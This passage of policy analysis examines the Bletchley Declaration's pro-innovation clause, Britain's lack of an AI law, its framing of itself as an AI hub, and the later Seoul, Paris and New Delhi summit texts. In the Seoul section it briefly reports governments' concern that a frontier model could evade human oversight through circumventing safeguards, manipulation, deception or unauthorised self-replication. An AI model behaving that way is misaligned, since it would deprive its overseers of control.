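The unequal verbs therefore came from the G20's text, agreed in New Delhi. The G20 leaders had said they *would* pursue such an approach, and the governments at Bletchley made that commitment considerably weaker. They also widened the risks covered, from those of "the use of AI" to those "associated with AI". The G20's wording might leave out dangers that arise while a company is still building or testing a model, which the Bletchley wording includes. Both changes make the Bletchley clause less favourable to light regulation than the text it copied.

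"Proportionate" may be a British addition. Donelan's foreword to the white paper called her policy "a proportionate and pro-innovation regulatory framework", using the same two words in reverse order. But proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, and the European Commission had described its draft AI Act as "balanced and proportionate", so the Europeans could also have asked for the word. It is not publicly known who brought "pro-innovation" to the G20, but by November 2023 the G20 members at Bletchley had already accepted it in a firmer form.

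### How the British policy worked

Under the white paper, the British government would not create an AI regulator or, at first, pass an AI law. It set out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust.
- Organisations should be suitably open about their AI systems and able to explain them.
- AI systems should treat people fairly.
- Someone should oversee each system and answer for it.
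- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. A chatbot that summarises an article poses different risks from one that gives medical advice, Donelan wrote, even if the underlying technology is the same. The government therefore wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. A central team in government would watch for new risks, help companies test products in a sandbox, and check whether the arrangement was working. After an initial period, ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the duty was unnecessary.

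Donelan argued that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach" could stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI, and that laws passed too early would burden businesses. But according to the white paper, companies had also told the government that existing law was a patchwork, and that the lack of general AI rules created uncertainty that could hold back innovation too. The five principles were supposed to solve this without a statute. So even the government that put "pro-innovation" in a title did not use the word to mean simply less regulation.

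The policy was a poor fit for frontier AI. A general-purpose model has so many uses that no single regulator is responsible for it, and some of the dangers in paragraph 4 of the declaration could arise before anyone has applied the model to a particular use. If a system helps a terrorist design a pathogen, the regulators of hospitals and banks are unlikely to have dealt with the company that built it.

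### Three governments with different policies

Britain, the EU and China all accepted the clause, although their policies on regulating AI already had little in common in November 2023.

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the final text when the summit met. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed other uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk, and their developers would have to manage risks, keep records and pass an assessment before selling the product. Chatbot developers would have to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine, and most other software faced no new duties. The commentary *UK Government White Paper on AI* said the British plan contrasted "sharply" with this one. But the Commission's draft also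 had a section of measures to support innovation, including sandboxes. In the month of the summit, France, Germany and Italy were arguing that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties, partly because they feared such duties would harm European start-ups.

China's rules on generative AI had been in force since 15 August 2023. Companies that offered generative AI services to the public had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their systems from producing banned content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider also had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. But the rules also committed the state to encouraging innovation and to supervising AI by category and grade. They exempted organisations that developed or used the technology without offering it to the public. A draft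 from April had been stricter.

| | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2023 | government policy, with no AI statute | draft law in its final negotiations | rules in force |
| How it sorted risks | each regulator judged uses in its own field | the law itself set classes, up to a ban | extra duties for services that could influence opinion |
| What it offered innovators | no early legislation | sandboxes, and few duties for low-risk uses | exemption for research and internal use |

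China censored chatbots, the EU was preparing heavy fines and Britain was avoiding legislation, yet each could plausibly call its policy pro-innovation and proportionate. None of them had to change anything to accept the clause, so their agreement is very weak evidence that they shared a preference for light rules.

### Did the clause encourage countries to compete?

A more worrying interpretation is that the vagueness itself did harm. AI companies and investors can choose where to work, and the declaration urges each country to favour innovation when setting its own rules. On this reading, the country with the lightest rules attracts companies, while people everywhere share the risk from dangerous models. Other countries then relax their own rules to keep up, and they all end up with weaker protection than they would have chosen together.

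The governments began paragraph 5 of the declaration by stating that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". Two sentences later, they left the choice of regulation to each country.

At least one signatory, Britain, already saw regulation as a way to compete. Donelan wrote in the white paper that Brexit had left the country free to choose rules that would make it an "AI superpower", and that its pro-innovation approach would be "a strong incentive" for overseas AI businesses to set up in the UK. A week before the summit, Sunak promised not to rush to regulate. None of this wording is in the declaration, and the white paper came first, so the clause can't have caused the British policy, though it could have made that sort of policy more respectable.

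The clause binds nobody, but the argument is about what governments come to see as normal, and non-binding texts can affect that. If the clause had worked in this way, one would expect ministers to quote it when defending lighter rules, and there is no well-known case of a government doing so. When British ministers explained in the autumn of 2026 why they had not introduced an AI bill, they gave other reasons. The lack of quotations doesn't settle the matter, because officials may absorb a sense of what is acceptable without citing a communiqué. But ministers who want lighter rules can already point to jobs, growth and foreign rivals, so they have little need of the clause.

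A better reply is that the clause permits strict laws. The EU agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, five weeks after the summit, and included duties for developers of general-purpose models. The clause evidently did not prevent this. A defender of the original argument could answer that strict rules in the EU would make lighter ones in the UK attractive.

How much a country's lighter rules attract AI developers depends on the kind of rule. The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, so a developer that moves to London still has to comply if it wants European customers. But rules on how companies train models, including copyright rules, usually apply where the training happens. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain for copying its pictures to train a model, but dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according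 to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). A company that trains its models abroad can avoid the British rules on training and still sell to British customers.

This matters for frontier AI because some of the most important safeguards apply inside a company before it sells anything, such as how it tests a model and whether the company can contain it. Those are the rules a company could escape by moving, so the worry about competition is more serious for loss of control than for risks such as biased recruitment software.

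A third reply is that the governments affirm in paragraph 7 that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. But that paragraph is about companies, and it does not require any government to hold them to it. The promise in paragraph 8 to build policies that "ensure safety" is a better counterweight because it is about what states should do. But the governments again allowed those policies to differ and set no minimum.

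The declaration's lack of a minimum standard seems a better ground for criticism than the word "pro-innovation". The governments could have agreed, for instance, that none of them would let a company release a frontier model without outside testing, and left any further rules to each country. With both China and the United States taking part, they may have had no chance of reaching such an agreement. The declaration did nothing to limit countries competing to regulate lightly, though the clause did little to start such a competition.

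### British AI law since the summit

Britain still had no law written for frontier AI in early December 2026. The Sunak government confirmed its approach in February 2024, but accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate once it understood the risks better. Labour then won the July election on a promise of binding rules. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*).

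The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 "notably omitted" the promised AI bill, wrote Jones (2026) in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers to create sandboxes across the economy for products including AI, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The Labour government had kept much of the Conservative policy of 2023.

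Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by the autumn, and pressure to legislate was growing. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In a direct criticism of regulating AI by its uses, the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complained that AI developers could pass liability on to the organisations that used their systems, although those organisations were often less able to prevent harm.

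Ministers were reluctant to commit themselves. A government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In a letter to the chair of another committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter does not mention Bletchley (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. This was a strange boast, because Britain had once hoped its rules would attract AI companies. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can train on licensed material, and those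 who use unlicensed material mostly risk a civil lawsuit.

On 12 October the government announced measures on AI incidents and cyber defence. Narayan told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" that build advanced AI to judge and control its dangers. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he also said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". They chose to do so through an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and energy companies.

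The government tabled an AI amendment to that bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it went much further, and that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both could be right, because much will depend on how ministers use the powers in those later rules. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), but the bill was still not law at the end of the month.

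Even if it passes, it will leave most of the gap open. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The government has no general legal power to access models, require safety evidence before release or stop a deployment. Its AI Security Institute, launched at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test advanced models. The MPs started from the pro-growth argument that Britain has to spread AI through the economy to "maximise the benefits", and that people will not adopt what they don't trust. In 2023 ministers had used much the same argument about trust to support a policy without legislation.

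Burnham has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs that common principles should come before further national law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" that November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes guardrails that include human control over AI, prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers.

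This could provide the common minimum that the governments left out at Bletchley, and it is the natural remedy if countries fear that others will undercut them. It also gives Britain a reason to continue without its own AI law during the talks. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the November summit, but his government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

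## How the British government presented the UK as an AI hub

Nothing in the Bletchley Declaration describes Britain as a hub, a home or a leader for AI. British ministers said those things in speeches, press releases and policy papers around the summit, and the other signatories never agreed to them. This *hub framing* combined three claims, often in the same speech:

- Britain would be the home of global AI regulation.
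- Britain would be the hub for testing whether advanced AI is safe.
- Britain was the best place to start or expand an AI company.

A country can achieve one of these aims without the others. The EU has written AI rules that foreign companies must follow, although few of the leading AI companies are European. The United States has most of those companies but no general AI law. The aims can also conflict, because a government that hopes to attract AI companies may hesitate to regulate them.

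### The idea before the summit

The hub framing predates Rishi Sunak's government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that Theresa May, then prime minister, told the Davos summit in January 2018 that she wanted Britain to be "the place to come and set up" for AI. A House of Lords committee was more cautious that year, comparing Britain's limited AI investment with that of the United States and China and warning that the country must define "a realistic role for itself" or become a passive observer. The committee thought that role might be to bring other countries together, and suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019. In 2021, Boris Johnson's government promised to make Britain "a global AI superpower".

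Ministers had been praising Britain as a base for AI companies for years, and the idea of hosting a summit was five years old. Sunak's main addition was that the state would test the most advanced models itself.

### Sunak's speeches in 2023

On 12 June 2023, five days after he announced the summit, Sunak spoke at London Tech Week, an annual industry event. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world for technology businesses. He promised £100 million for a taskforce on AI safety, which he said was more than any other government was spending. He also wanted the UK to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

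Sunak did not propose a building, perhaps the headquarters of an international agency, although a geographical home suggests one. He also did not mention a law or a treaty. He connected safety to business in a single sentence, "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", and did not explain the connection.

In October 2023, Rishi Sunak told his cabinet that Britain was "uniquely placed" to lead the international discussion as the "third most advanced country on AI", The National reported. It is unclear what measure he was using. In June he had said that Britain ranked third for "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than $1 billion, with 134 in a decade. By late October the claim was that Britain was "third in the world for tech", and in January 2025 a Labour minister called it the third largest AI market. The number of unicorns across all industries is a poor measure of strength in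 AI, and a country ranked third can still be far behind the one ranked second.

Sunak (2023) made the argument most fully in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. He warned that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity could lose control of it. He said that only the AI companies were testing their models for safety, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

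Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". His reasons were that Britain believed in innovation and would always have "a presumption to encourage it", and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government would instead set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. Sunak argued that companies could not be left to check themselves, but the institute would need their permission to examine their models.

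He presented that permission as a British advantage. AI companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", he said, and had given no other country the same access. He argued that making Britain a leader in safe AI would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment" from the technology. He added that all the leading AI companies had chosen the UK for their European headquarters. This was an exaggeration if Google and Meta count as leading AI companies, since both have long run their European business from Dublin. The claim was more accurate for the specialist labs, as Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

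### The launch of the institute

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the summit's second day. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak called it "a global hub on AI safety", and officials said it put the UK in prime position to become "the home of AI safety". In June he had spoken of a home for AI safety regulation, but by November the government had dropped the word "regulation".

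*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), states that the institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The paper also says the institute would make the UK "a global hub for safety research", deepen the country's "stake in this strategically important technology" and, by making AI safer, prepare the way for more people in Britain to use it.

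The press release said that world leaders and major companies had backed the institute, and it included their statements. The United States and Singapore agreed to work with the institute, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed it. The German government was more reserved, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's foundation and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation.

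### The supercomputers

That week, the UK government also announced that it had raised the budget of the AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers for researchers, from £100 million to £300 million (*Technology Secretary announces investment boost*). Of this, £225 million would pay for Isambard-AI, a machine at the University of Bristol with 5,000 Nvidia chips. Dawn, a smaller computer in Cambridge, would have more than 1,000 Intel chips.

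The government promised in its headline to make British AI supercomputing "30 times more powerful". The network would have over 30 times the capacity of the country's largest public AI computing tools, a comparison that excluded anything companies owned. Such a large increase can also reflect a low starting point.

Donelan presented the investment as support for safety research, and the safety taskforce would have priority access to the machines. But the government also planned to use them for drug discovery and clean energy. It promised they would be running from summer 2024. Ministers formally launched Isambard-AI in July 2025, when the government described the network as "fully up and running" and planned to expand it another twentyfold over five years.

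Isambard-AI now also has a more commercial role. In *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, the University of Bristol offers up to a million hours of chip time to each successful start-up in a government programme for British AI companies. This role is closer to the research half of the 2023 announcement than to the safety half, although helping companies compete is still a different aim from helping researchers find new drugs.

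### The American institute

Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute six days before the summit. On 1 November, the summit's first day, Kamala Harris announced a United States AI Safety Institute in a speech in London, as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Britain formally launched its own institute the next day, still calling it the world's first.

Some observers saw the timing as rivalry and thought the Americans were upstaging their host. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, so the United States arrived with its own policy. The official announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also used the language of leadership. In it, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, wanted the US to be "a global leader on innovative, safe, and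 responsible AI".

The officials described a partnership. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed the British institute and promised a formal agreement between it and its American counterpart. In the British press release, she said that the two would work "in lockstep". Sunak (2023) went further in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, saying that he had decided to establish both institutes "along with Vice President Kamala Harris". That seems to overstate his role, because the Americans traced their institute to Biden's executive order.

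Both readings can be true. The institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and tested a new Anthropic model together later that year. But the American decision weakened the claim that Britain was *the* hub. Most of the leading labs are American, and Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to ask frontier developers about their safety and security measures. The US government, which had much more power over these companies, was setting up to do similar work a week after Sunak had called Britain's access to models unique.

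### Labour's action plan

After winning the July 2024 election, Labour asked Matt Clifford, who had led the Bletchley negotiations for Sunak, to write a plan for AI. The government published it in January 2025 as DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) and largely accepted its recommendations within three days, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

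Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and "one of the biggest winners from AI". He recommended creating "national champions", British companies with a leading position in important parts of the industry. He didn't think the market would produce them unaided, and he compared the effort required to Japanese and Singaporean industrial policy in the 1960s. He also wanted to preserve Britain's pro-innovation approach to regulation.

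In *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the law firm Hogan Lovells saw a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". This fairly describes the two governments' main documents, but Sunak had made the case for growth at length in 2023. The change in the direction of the argument was more important. Sunak had said that leadership in safety would bring companies to Britain, whereas Clifford argued that having companies at the frontier would give Britain influence over AI's "values, safety and governance".

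The plan still covered safety. Clifford called the institute "a significant and growing source of international influence" and asked ministers to keep expanding it, but only one of his 50 recommendations was mainly about it.

### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris Statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The title of the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked security to growth. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

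Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". His account conflicts with the founding paper on one point. The paper listed the effect of AI on society, including biased outputs and discrimination, as one of four areas for early testing. Sunak had also mentioned bias when he announced the institute.

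Some press coverage exaggerated in the other direction. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) presented the renaming as a major change of approach, and *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand* (Coulter, 2025) linked it to Labour's retreat from calls to regulate AI. The institute did drop a subject and change its emphasis, but it kept working on safety, including the gravest risks. In his statement, Kyle said the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, plainly referring to loss of control. The institute has since published research on how AI persuades people and set up an international project on alignment.

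Kyle also kept the argument that the benefits of AI depend on safety. After describing the government's hopes for wealth and innovation, he told Parliament that "none of that is possible" unless Britain could reduce the risks.

The announcement of the new name included an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. The government was now testing Anthropic's models, considering them for its own use and hoping the company would help the economy grow. These roles are compatible if the testers are independent enough, but a bad test result would be awkward for several parts of the government.

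### Official language since then

For much of the following year, ministers talked mainly about business. DSIT's *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), a letter from the AI minister to a Lords committee, described the aim as making Britain "a world leading destination for developing and deploying AI". DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published that January, called AI a driver of "economic strength and hard power". In its foreword, the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the government would succeed in "winning for Britain" only if people were confident that AI was safe.

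Self-reliance then became a larger theme. When Kendall announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware in June, the government said Britain needed to be able to develop key technologies "securely here at home". Sunak had boasted that American companies were choosing London. Labour ministers still welcome those companies but also worry about depending on them.

Safety returned to the foreground in October, when Narayan (2026) called the safety of the public his "non-negotiable priority" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but that they achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. He concluded that the state needs institutions with real expertise, and praised the AI Security Institute. The institute has that expertise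 but, unlike the factory inspectors, still has no laws to enforce.

Twelve days later the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £165 million to protect against biological threats. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan said that the country could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The same package included up to £200 million in credits for AI models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

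Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement in 2027 revives the idea of Britain as a home for AI regulation. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) describes the plan as an attempt to put Britain "in the driving seat" on AI regulation, while the Prime Minister's Office presents it as a call for nations to act together. Hosting the talks would make Britain the place where countries negotiate AI rules, at least for a year, which is closer to what Sunak said in June 2023 than anything Sunak's government did.

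### Does safety expertise bring investment?

The economic case for the hub framing has several steps, which ministers rarely set out in full:

1. The government learns how to test advanced AI.
2. Companies give it access to their models, and the public comes to trust the technology.
3. AI companies and investors choose Britain.
4. Britain gains jobs and influence over how AI develops.

Companies provided access, but they promised it before the government had the expertise. By 12 June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give "early or priority access", and on 2 November the government said it had spent four months building its testing team. The companies must have had reasons other than the government's expertise, such as wanting outside testing or good relations with a friendly government.

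The institute developed its expertise later. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, according to DSIT. According to Clifford's plan, it was the first institute of its kind to test frontier models before release. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to share more technical information with it. A company has a reason to keep working with good testers because they may find problems that its own staff missed.

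However, the access is still voluntary, which affects the argument about regulation. Clifford wrote that any law on frontier models should make it "a top priority" to preserve the trust and collaboration that the institute had built. His concern was reasonable, because companies might tell a regulator less than they tell a partner. But voluntary access also gives companies influence over the rules, because they can threaten to cooperate less. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

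The link to public trust is weaker. In 2023 ministers offered no evidence that a testing institute would make people more willing to use AI, and it is not obvious how it could. The institute does not certify products, so a hospital manager cannot look up whether it considers a particular system safe. Honest testing may even reduce confidence, however useful its findings are to government. In November 2026 the institute warned Prime Minister Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

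Companies and investors have certainly come to London. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* (2026) gives figures for the office space that AI companies have leased there:

| Period | Square feet |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 130,000 |
| 2025 | 211,000 |
| January to April 2026 | 565,000 |

Anthropic has taken office space in London for 800 people, about four times its current staff there. OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023 and had over 100 staff there two years later. In February 2026 it said London would become its largest research centre outside the US, though it gave no figures for jobs or investment. It had about 30 researchers there at the time, while Google DeepMind had around 2,000 staff in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

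It is much less clear that safety attracted them. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, long before any government tested AI models, and has drawn researchers to the city ever since. The Next Web attributes the recent rush to "talent and money" and reports that the newcomers are squeezing local start-ups. Kendall said that OpenAI's decision confirmed Britain as the place for AI that is "both safe and transformative" (Laleye, 2026, *UK set for jobs boost*). OpenAI did say that its London staff would work on safe model development, among other things, so safety may have played some part. Showing that it mattered much would require comparing London with similar cities whose governments had no such institute, and ministers have not published such a comparison.

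Data centres are a harder test, because they depend less on researchers and the institute's reputation cannot lower their electricity costs. The government credits its AI Growth Zones, areas with easier planning and access to power, with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Much of that money has presumably not been spent yet, since DSIT wrote in the same document that it had yet to take the zones "from designation to delivery". In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its main infrastructure project in the country, over energy costs and emerging AI regulation, according to Quinn of the technology news site DIGIT.

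The case that the institute has influence is stronger. It housed the secretariat for Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, and it chairs an international network of government bodies that test AI. The British government also listens to it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript in which the prime minister reads MPs a passage from the institute's letter warning that companies are now using AI to build their next models.

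But this influence did not depend on investment. Other governments listen to the institute because it knows a lot about frontier models, and they would presumably still listen if OpenAI had put its researchers in Paris. The influence is also over what governments understand, which is different from power over what companies do. Expertise has given Britain access and influence abroad, but the claim that it also attracts investment is still mostly unproven.

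### National promotion, or a reason to pay?

The hub framing arguably turned a safety summit into an advertisement for Britain. Donelan's report to Parliament a week later is good evidence for this. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), she said the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". Under the summit's fifth objective, using AI for good around the world, most of the money she listed was for Britain: £100 million for AI in the life sciences, £118 million for skills and £32 million for UK Biobank, a health database. She listed the £80 million programme for Africa last.

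Summit hosts often boast like this, and it did little harm in itself, especially as none of it got into the declaration. The more serious worry is that a government that wants to attract AI companies will be reluctant to restrain them. Sunak argued that nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write laws for it. That was reasonable in 2023, but it has become less convincing as the institute has learned more.

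The opposite view is that the British government paid for safety work only because it served the national interest. Research that makes AI safer helps every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each government has an incentive to let others pay for it, which economists call a public good problem. A government that expects jobs and prestige in return has a reason to pay anyway. On 26 October, Sunak said that sharing the institute's work with the world was right "morally" and also "the right thing economically".

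The funding record fits this explanation. Sunak's £100 million taskforce became a permanent institute. Labour gave it £240 million in 2025, despite talking far more about growth, and the extra £120 million followed in 2026. A purely altruistic programme might not have survived a change of government and a tight budget. But fear could also explain much of the funding record, since Sunak cited an assessment by the intelligence agencies and Labour increased the funding as warnings about AI grew more urgent.

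On balance, the defenders seem right that national interest helped to fund an unusually capable institute. The critics also seem right about regulation, because national interest probably made ministers slower to give the institute legal powers. It also influenced what the institute studied. Work on weapons and cyber-attacks is easy to justify as national security, and Labour dropped bias as a topic.

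A safety budget justified by economic promises is vulnerable if those promises fail. In October 2026 the Treasury said that its security package "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". Sunak had made the same argument three years earlier, and the Treasury still offered no evidence that investors were choosing Britain for that reason.

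## The declaration compared with the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts

Governments agreed four main texts at the three AI summits that followed Bletchley: two in Seoul, one in Paris and one in New Delhi. None is legally binding. A different group of governments agreed each text, which complicates the comparison, because ten allied leaders can agree on wording that ninety governments would find much harder to settle.

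| Text | Date | Who agreed | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris Statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | no | no | yes |
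| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | yes | yes | yes |

### The leaders' declaration in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. The leaders met by video, in the same small group that had met on Bletchley's second day, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026). China was not in that group, so the Seoul Declaration is not a close counterpart to the Bletchley Declaration.

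Innovation already appeared in paragraphs 1 and 5 of the Bletchley Declaration, but not as a goal equal to safety. The Seoul Declaration gave it that status. In the text published by the UK government, the leaders recognise that "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity are inter-related goals". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about the technology, is therefore only partly right to treat Seoul as the point where innovation joined the global agenda.

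The Seoul Declaration calls for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems" without mentioning industry or investment, and the word "growth" does not appear. It is equally brief on severe risk, referring only to "the broad range of risks from AI". It does improve on Bletchley's pro-innovation clause, which asked for regulation that maximises AI's benefits but only takes its risks into account. The Seoul text aims to maximise the benefits and "address" the risks, which is more demanding.

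Listing three goals together leaves open what happens when they conflict. An annex on safety science comes closer to settling this. In it, the leaders affirm that safety is "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". This treats safety as a means to innovation, much as paragraph 1 of the Bletchley Declaration treats it as a means to AI's benefits.

The leaders' pledges were still mostly about safety. They supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and wanted to link them in an international network. They also noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made by companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI and others promised in these commitments to develop frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier systems tolerable.

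### The ministers' statement on severe risk

The statement that ministers agreed the next day is a better match for the Bletchley Declaration, because 25 of its 27 countries had endorsed the declaration in 2023. Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the statement's list, and Mexico and New Zealand are new.

The Seoul ministerial statement is the most specific text in the series about danger. It drops the Bletchley Declaration's word "catastrophic", but it uses "severe" eight times and describes two ways in which frontier AI could cause severe harm. In the copy that the Australian Government published, a model might help non-state actors develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

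The Bletchley Declaration mentioned only "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", after a sentence about AI systems seeking influence was dropped from the draft. Six months later, the Seoul ministerial statement restored something close to that idea by mentioning a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its capability. The distinction is important because a system might be able to deceive people but never do so.

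There is little evidence that China had kept such language out at Bletchley. China was absent, but so were two other Bletchley countries, and by May 2024 ministers had the interim version of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, which did not exist when the Bletchley text was written.

The ministers also planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". A threshold here is a level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, beyond which a model is too dangerous without extra safeguards. The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. This was the only plan for dangerous models in these texts that had a deadline, so outsiders could later check whether governments had met it.

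Ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available". That wording would not cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

The same ministers wrote much more about industry than the Bletchley governments had. They intended to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance "to revolutionize productivity", and to help start-ups and smaller firms access AI resources. They also recognised "the importance of governance approaches that foster innovation", whereas the Bletchley governments had recognised only that countries should consider the importance of such an approach. The ministers added that AI's benefits "should be shared equitably", an idea from the G20 text that was missing at Bletchley. Like the leaders, they did not use the word "growth".

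Ministers in Seoul described the dangers of AI in more detail than governments had in 2023, but made their firmest statements about opportunity. This reversed the pattern at Bletchley, where governments "resolved" to act on risk and "welcomed" efforts to promote growth. The Seoul ministers wrote four times that they were "committed", always under innovation or inclusivity: to resources for start-ups, resources for researchers, AI education, and support for advances in AI technology. On safety they mostly "recognize", "plan" and "aim", and their one "resolve" concerns future scientific reports.

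Both the risk passages and the opportunity passages grew in Seoul, and ministers did not present either subject as a reason to neglect the other. They called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", without making that depend on the benefits.

### What the Paris signatories kept and dropped

The final text of the Paris Statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives a total of 61 countries and blocs. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are not on the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The last two refused to sign, for different reasons.

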